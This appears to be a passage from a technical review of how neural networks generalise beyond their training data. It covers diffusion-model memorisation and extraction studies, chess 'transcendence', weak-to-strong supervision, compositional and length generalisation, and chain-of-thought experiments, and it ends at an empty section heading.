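A network that can copy its training set may not do so if training stops early enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and examined the images generated during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

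Networks with 4 million parameters reached their best picture quality after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces they were trained on. They began copying after about 300 steps per training face, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, the networks made good pictures that were not copies. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before its pictures reached their best quality.

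Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the exact score, which changes direction abruptly from one image's surroundings to the next when there are many training images and little noise left. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth version of the exact score is close to the score for faces in general. Only much longer training adds the fine detail that leads to individual images. The delay still grew with the number of faces when every training step used all of them. Each network had then processed every one of its images equally often after a given number of steps, so repeated exposure to each image is not the cause.

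This account is compatible with the patch theory. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the training algorithm selects one of them. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot represent the exact score, so it never begins to copy training images.

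Wider networks learn faster but start copying their training images sooner. With a fixed number of training steps, they should therefore need more images to avoid copying. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this pattern for cosmological images. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of generated images that were new rose from 34% to 100% for a smaller U-Net, but only from 17% to 84% for a larger one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports the same effect of network size for photographs of churches and everyday objects.

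Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with at most 16 million parameters, using a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. With the usual algorithm, Adam, the same two phases appeared on artificial data, but after far fewer steps. A developer therefore cannot use these figures to predict when a large commercial generator will start to copy. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), earlier work left open when more powerful models make the transition on complex datasets.

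### Copies from deployed generators

Large image generators do copy some of their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) studied a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, 175 million pictures in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, and compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 copies by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 when they included near-copies identified by eye.

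That is about 3 copies for every 10,000 captions, in a search aimed at the images most likely to be copied. Ordinary users would presumably see copies less often, but the search could have missed some because it covered only a small part of the training set. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Duplication matters partly because an image that appears 100 times has 100 terms in the exact score's weighted average, which gives it 100 times the weight of a single copy.

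Other generators copied more than Stable Diffusion did. Google's Imagen, which has 2 billion parameters, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images that Nasr and colleagues tried. It also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, whereas the same method found none among 10,000 such images for Stable Diffusion. The researchers suggest that Imagen copied more because it was larger and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset, which agrees with the later experiments on small networks. They also trained 16 small generators on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and recovered 1,280 of its images, or 2.5%, from about a million generated pictures.

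*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, notes that developers can reduce copying by removing duplicates from the training set. But this does not eliminate copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. He found that systems with de-duplicated training sets still produced "template verbatims", in which most of a training image reappears intact. Comparing whole images can miss these copies unless the parts that differ are masked.

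Failure to extract an image is also weak evidence that a model has not memorised it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training set, and that models without text prompts are harder to test because nobody can steer them towards a particular image.

### New pictures without new abilities

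The same generator can therefore copy some training images and also make new ones. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. The answer depends partly on how generalising is defined. If it means producing images that do not depend on which examples the model was trained on, the face generators of Kadkhodaie and colleagues generalised.

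That is enough to show that image generators can exceed their training data in the first sense, by producing new outputs. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because the random starting noise supplies the roughly 27 bits needed to choose one of 100 million mosaics.

However, none of these experiments shows a new ability. The networks removed noise, as they were trained to do, from the kinds of picture they were trained on. For small convolutional networks, a program that stores the training images and applies Kamb and Ganguli's formula makes nearly the same pictures without learning anything. Generating a new face does not show that a network can combine concepts that never appeared together in its training data, or that it can do anything other than make images.

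## Can a model do better than the people it imitates?

Zhang and colleagues use the term transcendence for a model performing better than every source it learned from. This is a harder test than generating a new face, which doesn't have to be better than the photographs in the training data. The researchers measure performance by expected reward. In chess, the reward could be 1 for the best move and 0 for any other.

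### Why exact imitation is not enough

Suppose the training data come from k sources, each equally likely to have answered any given question. A language model's training loss is lowest when its probabilities match those in the data. With unlimited data, a perfect learner would therefore give each answer y to a question x its average probability across the sources:

model(y|x) = (1/k) Σ sourceᵢ(y|x)

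If the model picks its answers at random with these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the sources' expected rewards. An average can't be higher than its largest term, so the model can't beat the best source. A perfect imitator of three players who find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time would find it 40% of the time.

However, a model doesn't have to pick answers in proportion to their probabilities. Most language models have a setting called temperature (τ). The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature close to 0 makes the model pick the most likely answer almost every time.

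Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of three worse moves 20% of the time. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 57%, and at 0.1 to 99.7%. A model that always picks the most likely move is in effect playing the move that would win a vote among the players, and it finds the best move 100% of the time.

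The vote helps only if the players' errors differ. If they all make the same wrong move in the other 60% of cases, that move wins the vote. The model that takes the most likely move is then always wrong, so it does worse than the players.

A model that learns from several players can find the best move even when each of them usually misses it, if their mistakes differ. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise moves a bishop, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise moves a pawn. Each player's most common move is a mistake, but in their combined games the best move is the most common, at 40%, and the two mistakes have 30% each. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can also do better than a single source who knows the best answer but sometimes replaces it with a random one.

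### Chess models that beat their teachers

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the online chess site Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500, which the researchers put at around the average. The models learned to predict the text of a game record one character at a time. They were never given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

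Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level. Maia 1, an earlier program that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, also plays at about 1500.

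Low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model's moves matched Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. One would expect this if the players' blunders are scattered.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources' errors were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like someone rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. Players are more likely to share mistakes that come from not understanding a position. The researchers measured how varied players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most in the games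 of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. This supports their explanation, but most positions after the opening occur only once, so they could not measure variety in much of the game.

They also found that language models of several sizes answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperature. That experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it shows that removing noise helps, but not that the models achieved transcendence.

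### Voting, choosing an expert and combining facts

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can do better than all of its sources. They call voting skill denoising. In skill selection, the model follows whichever source knows the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could.

They tested all three on a network of about 54,500 facts linking some 25,000 people, places and other things. They kept the structure of a real database but had a language model replace the names with invented ones, so that no model could have learned the facts in pretraining. Simulated sources then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences stating facts, such as who governs a certain place. When a source did not know a fact, it wrote a false version by substituting another name of the same type.

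In the denoising test, each source gave the right answer for a random 20% of the facts and made its errors independently. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on 100 such sources and completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. For a typical fact, about 20 sources give the right answer and the other 80 spread their errors over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common.

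People often share the same misconceptions, and then a vote doesn't correct them. Selection can still work if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 50% on an exam split equally between the two subjects. If each wrote 80% of the training text on their own subject and the other wrote the rest, a model that imitates them exactly scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% in both subjects.

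The imitator beats both sources without a low temperature. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that every source was equally likely to have answered any question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer had each written half the text on both subjects, the model would be back at 50%. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that an exact imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

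Here r_a(x) is source a's expected reward on question x, and g(a|x) is the chance that text about x came from a. The condition requires that, on average over the test questions, the source that is better on a question also writes more about it.

In the selection test, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. GPT-2 reached nearly perfect accuracy in both cases if there were enough sources and they wrote mostly about the areas they knew. Its accuracy fell as sources wrote more about other areas. Real authors presumably stick to what they know on some subjects but not on others.

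### Questions that no source could answer

Abreu and colleagues tested skill generalisation with two-hop questions, which require two linked facts. One source might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer received, but neither alone could name the award received by the film's writer. The sources in this test wrote only true facts.

A language model with 1 billion parameters was trained on all the single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts that one source could have worked out alone. It learned almost all the single facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of two-hop questions that needed facts from two sources. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type for the second fact, such as the award that the most people received, would score 20%.

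The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect more two-hop examples to help. A learner could store every two-hop answer separately, using one entry per example, or store the single facts and look up two in a row, using one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of storage for combining them. With enough two-hop examples, the second method is simpler, so a learner biased toward simple solutions should find it. Accuracy did rise steadily with the number of examples. But 80,000 examples is well above 54,500 facts, so unless combining facts takes a lot of storage, the network should already have learned the second method. At 34% accuracy, it had evidently not learned to apply that method reliably, which fits the earlier warning that proofs about simple rules may not describe the solutions training produces.

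Describing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%, while rephrasing the two-hop examples had no effect. Having the model write out the intermediate step, naming the film's writer before the award, raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because each of the two facts the model writes is one that some source knows. A model can therefore answer a question that none of its sources could answer, by taking steps that were each possible for at least one of them. Other tests of combination vary the kind of parts and the number of steps.

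Abreu and colleagues exclude what they call skill discovery from their framework. Zhang and colleagues similarly limit their claim about the chess result. They describe it as the removal of errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Every good move by their models could have come from the players' own games, whereas a program that learns by playing against itself has no human games to imitate.

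### Learning from a weaker model

The sources can also be other models, as in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI experiments that first appeared in 2023. The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used weak models to stand in for the people.

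They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

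If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students beat their weak supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% with an extra loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

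Burns and colleagues attribute these gains to what the strong model learned in pretraining. The weak labels indicate which task to do, and the strong model can then do it better than the weaker model that produced the labels. If so, the strong model has exceeded the source of its labels, but not necessarily the sources of its pretraining data.

Later experiments support this. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters that averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.4% before training on the teacher's labels and 86.0% afterward. Most of the student's lead over its teacher therefore existed before the weak-to-strong training.

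Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different stages of pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that a student's improvement eventually stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

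*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists possible causes other than pretraining, drawn from mathematical work. The student may have more capacity than the teacher, face a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or train too briefly to learn all the teacher's errors. The paper adds a case in which teacher and student have equal capacity but the student sees too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. In all of these cases, as with the image generators, the student can do something new because it copies imperfectly.

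The size of the benefit depends on the task. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks. For some target functions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. For others, the student does not improve on its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports that the method can also fail when the data contain misleading patterns, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. The paper proposes retraining the student on the examples about which the student is most confident.

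Until recently, students trained on a teacher's labels usually fell short of models trained on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues narrowed this gap by training a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each label was correct, and keeping only the labels most likely to be right. The 14-billion-parameter student then scored 87.1%, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels. But the small network needs some correctly labelled data from a related source, and it works less well when the form of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

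Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether AI agents could improve the training method itself. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five more days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of that figure may reflect tuning to the test. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, neither of which they had used to develop it.

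Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. The method corrects the weak labels using the strong model's own preferences between two replies, but those preferences, at least as the researchers measured them, were too slight to correct much. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting these preferences would help, but they have not yet tested one.

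## Do models handle combinations and ranges they never saw?

To answer the two-hop questions of Abreu and colleagues, a model had to combine facts it had learned separately. Models face a similar problem when a familiar shape appears in a familiar colour but the two never appeared together in training, or when an input is longer or larger than any training example. Experiments can show which rule a network learns in such cases and what would make it learn a better one.

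### Systematicity and SCAN

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were a poor model of the mind. They pointed to a property they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts and follow the same rule. They accepted that someone could train a network to handle both sentences, but objected that a network could also learn one without the other.

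Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned this argument into a test called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and has to write out the actions, in this case WALK WALK. When Lake and Baroni held out commands at random, their networks got nearly all of them right. In a harder version, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with many longer commands for other verbs. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best one got about 1% right. A person who learns the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice".

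In 2023 Lake and Baroni offered a solution. They trained an ordinary transformer on many short episodes, each with its own small invented language. In each episode, the network saw some commands with the correct outputs, then had to interpret new combinations of the same words. Memorising what the words meant didn't help, because their meanings changed in the next episode. After this training, the network interpreted new combinations of made-up words about as well as people did, and it made very few errors on SCAN's tests of new combinations. But it still failed when the correct output was longer than any in training.

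This method is a form of meta-learning. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), each training episode simulates the difference between training and testing, so the network practises dealing with that difference. The developers therefore have to know in advance what kind of difference to expect. One could also say that a skill the network has practised thousands of times is no longer outside its training distribution. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about architecture also holds, since transformers with ordinary training failed.

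### More examples or more combinations

SCAN's language is very small. CFQ, a 2020 benchmark from Google researchers, uses more realistic English questions, such as which art director of a certain film was a parent of a certain person. The network has to translate each question into a database query. The developers generated the questions from a known set of grammar rules, so they can split them into training and test sets that use the same rules about equally often but combine them very differently. They call the size of the difference in combinations compound divergence. A transformer trained on about 100,000 examples was over 98% accurate at a divergence of 0 but under 20% accurate at 0.7.

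Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, increased the training set to nearly 900,000 examples without changing the model's size or number of training steps. Even at a divergence of 0.2, the error rate was about ten times as high as with a random split. The extra data did help at high divergence, where errors were still falling at the largest training sizes, while errors on the random split levelled off at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples. Adding new sentence structures to the grammar raised the error rate more than adding new words did.

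Larger models did not clearly solve the problem either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of similar tasks in which fine-tuned models generally got no better, or got worse, as their size increased. In-context learning, where a model picks up the task from examples in its prompt, improved with size but still performed worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

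Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of examples and the number of combinations separately. They used pictures with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour. If each property has n possible values, the pairings form a grid of n × n cells. The training pictures come from k cells in each row and column, and the test pictures come from the rest. In the earlier example of ten shapes and ten colours, n = 10 and k = 2.

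The networks had to name both properties of each picture. In a basic version with three values per property, they trained on six of the nine pairings and became almost perfect on those. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27 to 95%. Some properties were much easier than others, and in every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17%.

Training on up to four times as many pictures of the same pairings still left drops of 60 to 80%. In that experiment k was 1, so each shape came in only one colour. A network could therefore name every shape in training correctly from its colour alone, no matter how many pictures of the same pairings were added.

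Training on more varied pairings did help. When training covered less than 10% of the pairings, accuracy on the unseen ones was no better than chance. Accuracy reached 60 to 80% when training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the pairings, and exceeded 90% on most of the collections when it covered more. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the test to choose the best version of each network.

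Even large image datasets leave out many combinations of objects and properties. Uselis and colleagues found that "tiny seat" and "melted apple", for example, rarely or never occur in LAION-400M, a widely used collection of captioned images. They also tested CLIP and DINO, two families of image models pretrained on large datasets, by training small classifiers on the models' internal representations. These classifiers handled unseen combinations better than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved when they were trained on more combinations.

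### Why two pairings per value can be enough

In the networks that coped well with unseen pairings, the internal representation of a picture was close to a sum:

representation(shape, colour) = u(shape) + v(colour)

A triangle then contributes the same numbers, u(triangle), whatever its colour. Uselis and colleagues prove that a classifier using such representations needs only two pairings per value to label all the other pairings correctly.

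To see why, consider a classifier that multiplies the numbers in the representation by fixed weights and adds up the results to give a score for "circle". Since the representation is a sum, the score is also a sum, with one part that depends on shape and another that depends on colour:

score = a(shape) + b(colour)

Suppose the classifier has learned to give every circle in the training data a score of 1 and every other shape a score of 0. If circles come in red and green, both must score 1, so b(red) = b(green). If squares come in green and blue, both must score 0, so b(green) = b(blue). Each shape links two colours. If these links connect all ten colours, b is the same for every colour, and the score depends only on shape. The classifier is then right about the 80 unseen pairings as well as the 20 it trained on. If each shape and each colour appeared in only one pairing, there would be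 no links, so b could differ from colour to colour.

The proof also assumes that the shape and colour parts are nearly independent of each other (together they must span 2n − 1 dimensions), which is impossible if the representation has fewer dimensions than that. More importantly, it assumes that the representation is additive. In the experiments, networks developed a strongly additive representation only when training covered at least three quarters of the pairings. Two pairings per value may therefore be enough to train the classifier but far too few for the network underneath it to learn an additive representation.

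### When scale helps

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, are more optimistic about scale. They made artificial tasks by choosing up to K parts from a stock of M. Each part is a table of weights. A weighted sum of the chosen tables defines a small network, and the model has to reproduce that network's outputs. The number of possible tasks grows roughly as M^K, so even a small stock gives many tasks. They give the model an input and a description of the task, and test it on combinations that were not in its training data.

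As the number of tasks grew, plain networks became almost perfect on unseen combinations. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that this is because networks tend to find simple solutions. The number of neurons needed to memorise every task grows exponentially, but they prove that a network can combine the parts using a number that grows only in proportion to M. They could not prove that gradient descent finds such a network.

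Scale helped only if the training tasks covered the parts well. When a part never appeared in training, the networks generally failed on tasks that needed it. They also did noticeably worse when some parts were rare, though making a few parts especially common did no harm.

The training combinations also had to be connected. Suppose five of the ten shapes appear only in the first five colours, and the other five shapes appear only in the remaining colours. The colours in the classifier example then form two separate groups, and b can have a different value in each. Redhardt and colleagues prove for their own tasks that no learner is guaranteed to succeed when the training combinations split like this.

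They also tested four publicly available image generators on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on types of prompt where a simple classifier could identify the requested parts from the generator's internal activity. How well the classifier did this accounted for 49 to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that models combine concepts well when they represent them separately.

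Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) found no similar benefit from larger models in *COGITAO*. Their models receive a grid of coloured objects and a code for one or more transformations, such as moving an object up or rotating it by 90 degrees, and must produce the transformed grid. In one experiment, the models trained on three transformations, separately and in pairs, with one pairing held back. Four types of transformer, each with about a million parameters, got 16.5 to 81% of grids right on familiar pairings but only 0 to 0.1% on the held-back one. Neither enlarging the models to 25 million parameters nor using ten times as many training grids made a noticeable difference.

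These results are compatible with those of Redhardt and colleagues because the two groups scaled up different things. Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of combinations, using sets of 8 to 32 parts. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues used only three transformations in each experiment, so their larger training sets contained more grids but no new pairings. With so few pairings, a network can easily learn each one as a separate task. In some runs, most of the wrong answers exactly matched the output of a familiar sequence of transformations, but in others few or none did.

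The tasks also differ in difficulty. Weights can be added in any order, and a small error in the sum makes little difference, but the order of two grid transformations often matters, and a grid with one wrong cell counts as wrong. One of the networks got 30 to 51% of grids right on an unseen pairing when the three transformations were all simple movements. COGITAO has 28 transformations, so training on many of them at once would be a better test of whether scale helps.

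A robot experiment also suggests that variety matters. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the commands its vocabulary allowed. With 180 possible commands, it carried out 85.1% of those it had not learned, compared with 29% with 48 possible commands. However, the larger vocabulary also gave it more commands to learn from, 60 rather than 16, so variety alone may not explain the difference.

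Large pretrained models solve more of the grid problems but also do worse on new pairings. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave several of them five worked examples in the prompt, along with the names of the transformations. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 39 of 50 problems when the examples included the required pairing, but only 14 when they did not. Newer models have since replaced those in the test. Nobody outside the companies knows what was in the tested models' training data, so it may have included the pairings.

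### Straight lines beyond the data

In the late 1990s the psychologist Gary Marcus gave an example of a network failing outside its training range. The network has to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which end in 0. It learns to copy 1010 correctly, but given the odd number 1111, it outputs 1110. People who see the same examples usually guess that they should copy the whole number.

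The network fails because of how gradient descent changes its weights. In the simplest version, each output digit has its own set of weights, one for each input digit. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input digit is always 0 in training, so the weights that multiply it never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0 in training, so the network learns to output 0 there whatever the other digits are. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help with the last, because the last output digit has separate weights.

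Even numbers in binary all end in 0, so they fit "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" equally well. A network that used the same weights for every digit, as convolutional networks do for every part of a picture, would copy the last digit correctly. But its designer would have built in the assumption that every digit follows the same rule.

Networks that predict quantities have a similar problem. Many are built from a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A network that multiplies ReLU outputs by weights and adds them also has a graph made of straight pieces, with a finite number of corners. Beyond the last corner, the graph continues in a straight line.

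Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. With enough short pieces, it can follow the curve closely in that range. At x = 1 the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. If the network's graph has the same slope there and no corners further out, its output for larger x is

f(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1)

At x = 3 this gives 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. More examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit in that range but provide no information about the curve beyond it.

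One solution is to describe the numbers differently, for example by giving the network log x and having it predict log y when x is positive. If y = x², then log y = 2 log x, which is a straight line, so a network that continues the line will correctly give 9 at x = 3. But this makes other problems harder. A network could extend y = 2x + 1 perfectly from the ordinary numbers, but if it learned from the logarithms for x between 0 and 1, continuing in a straight line would give about 6.2 at x = 3 instead of 7. The developer has to know something about the rule to choose a good description.

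### Longer inputs

For language models, an important range is input length. Handling inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation. Transformers process all positions in a sequence at once, so they need some way to represent where each item is. In some models, each position has its own learned label. The labels for positions beyond the training length are never trained, so there is no reason to expect the model to handle those positions correctly.

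Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues compared transformers that label the positions of grid cells in different ways. The models learned a single transformation on grids 10 to 15 cells wide and were tested on grids 16 to 20 cells wide. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 2.1% for a transformer with learned labels. It fell only from 98.0% to 77.0% for one that calculates labels from rows and columns and also uses the relative positions of cells. That transformer had other features designed for grids, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Its accuracy fell much further, from 85.0% to 26.6%, when the objects were larger than those in training.

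Labels can help more when they reflect the structure of a task. In 2024 Hanseul Cho and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers, giving digits with the same place value the same label, so that the units digits of both numbers and the answer shared a label. A transformer with only one layer, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, could then add numbers of up to 200 digits. A transformer can therefore handle much longer inputs than it trained on, but in this case the researchers had used labels to mark which digits belong together.

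### Reasoning in steps

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, could help with both new combinations and longer problems. Each step may be familiar even when the whole problem is new, which is why writing out steps helped with two-hop questions. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

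The main experiments used strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result as well as the answer.

The models scored 100% on pairs of operations from their training data. When they trained on three of the four possible pairs, they always wrote correct steps for the fourth but got only 0.01% of the answers right. When they trained on the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other, their answers were always right, because the order does not affect the result, but the steps they wrote were always wrong.

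Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and often added or removed letters to reach four. Models trained on a fixed number of operations also failed when the number changed.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data. They support this with a theorem. If the penalty for one example can never exceed B, then, apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

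test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ

Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The theorem does not explain the failures on unseen pairs of operations, however. If none of the test problems could appear in training, Δ is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the test error is at most the training error plus 2B. Since the error can't exceed B, the theorem is compatible with both perfect success and total failure.

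Critics objected that the models were too small to tell us much about real language models. The experiments now include models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the artificial data. The results were similar, which partly answers the objection, though the largest language models are much bigger.

The narrow training data may be a more serious limitation. Training on only two operations does little to push a model toward a general method for combining them, as in the grid experiments with three transformations. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a very small amount of data from the missing task quickly fixed the failures. The models may therefore have been close to a general solution, but they needed examples of the new task to reach it.

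### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can make accurate predictions without learning the rule that would let it go beyond its training data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted their next positions. Newton's law of gravitation explains these paths by a force proportional to the product of two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the model relied on anything like this law.

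Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They then had a program search for a formula that matched the predicted forces. It found incorrect laws, which differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned shortcuts for the task it trained on.

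The model may still have learned something general about orbits. Kepler accurately described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them with gravity, and a model that had learned Kepler's laws could predict positions well without representing forces. But Kepler's laws would not help it with tides or falling apples, which Newton's law also covers.

### What counts as interpolation

Balestriero and colleagues showed that the number of training examples needed to keep new examples inside the training set's convex hull (all the weighted averages of its examples) grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The common explanation for such failures, that networks can only interpolate, is therefore almost always false if interpolating means staying inside that hull.

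A simple calculation gives an idea of why. For a new picture to be inside the hull, each of its pixels must at least lie between the darkest and brightest values that the pixel has in the training pictures. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures and the pixel's brightness varies continuously and at random. The new picture is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it has the highest or lowest is 2/1001, or about 0.2%. With 784 independent pixels, the chance that none of them falls outside its range is

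(1 − 2/1001)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.21

About 79% of new pictures are therefore outside the hull because at least one pixel is extreme. Most of the others are outside it too, because the hull also restricts how the pixels can vary together. Pixels in real pictures are not independent, but Balestriero and colleagues found that new examples from real image collections usually fall outside the hull as well. Networks often classify such pictures correctly, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

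A test can also look like extrapolation when it isn't. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict the properties of materials. They left whole groups of materials out of the training data, such as all those with a certain chemical element or type of structure. Many of the tests turned out to be easy, even for boosted trees, a simpler method than deep learning.

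The researchers found that most of the test materials lay in regions of the models' representation space that the training data covered well, so leaving an element out of training did not necessarily make materials containing it unfamiliar to the models. The models did badly on materials outside these regions, where more data or longer training helped little or even made the results worse.

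## Can an image generator do other work without a new training pipeline?

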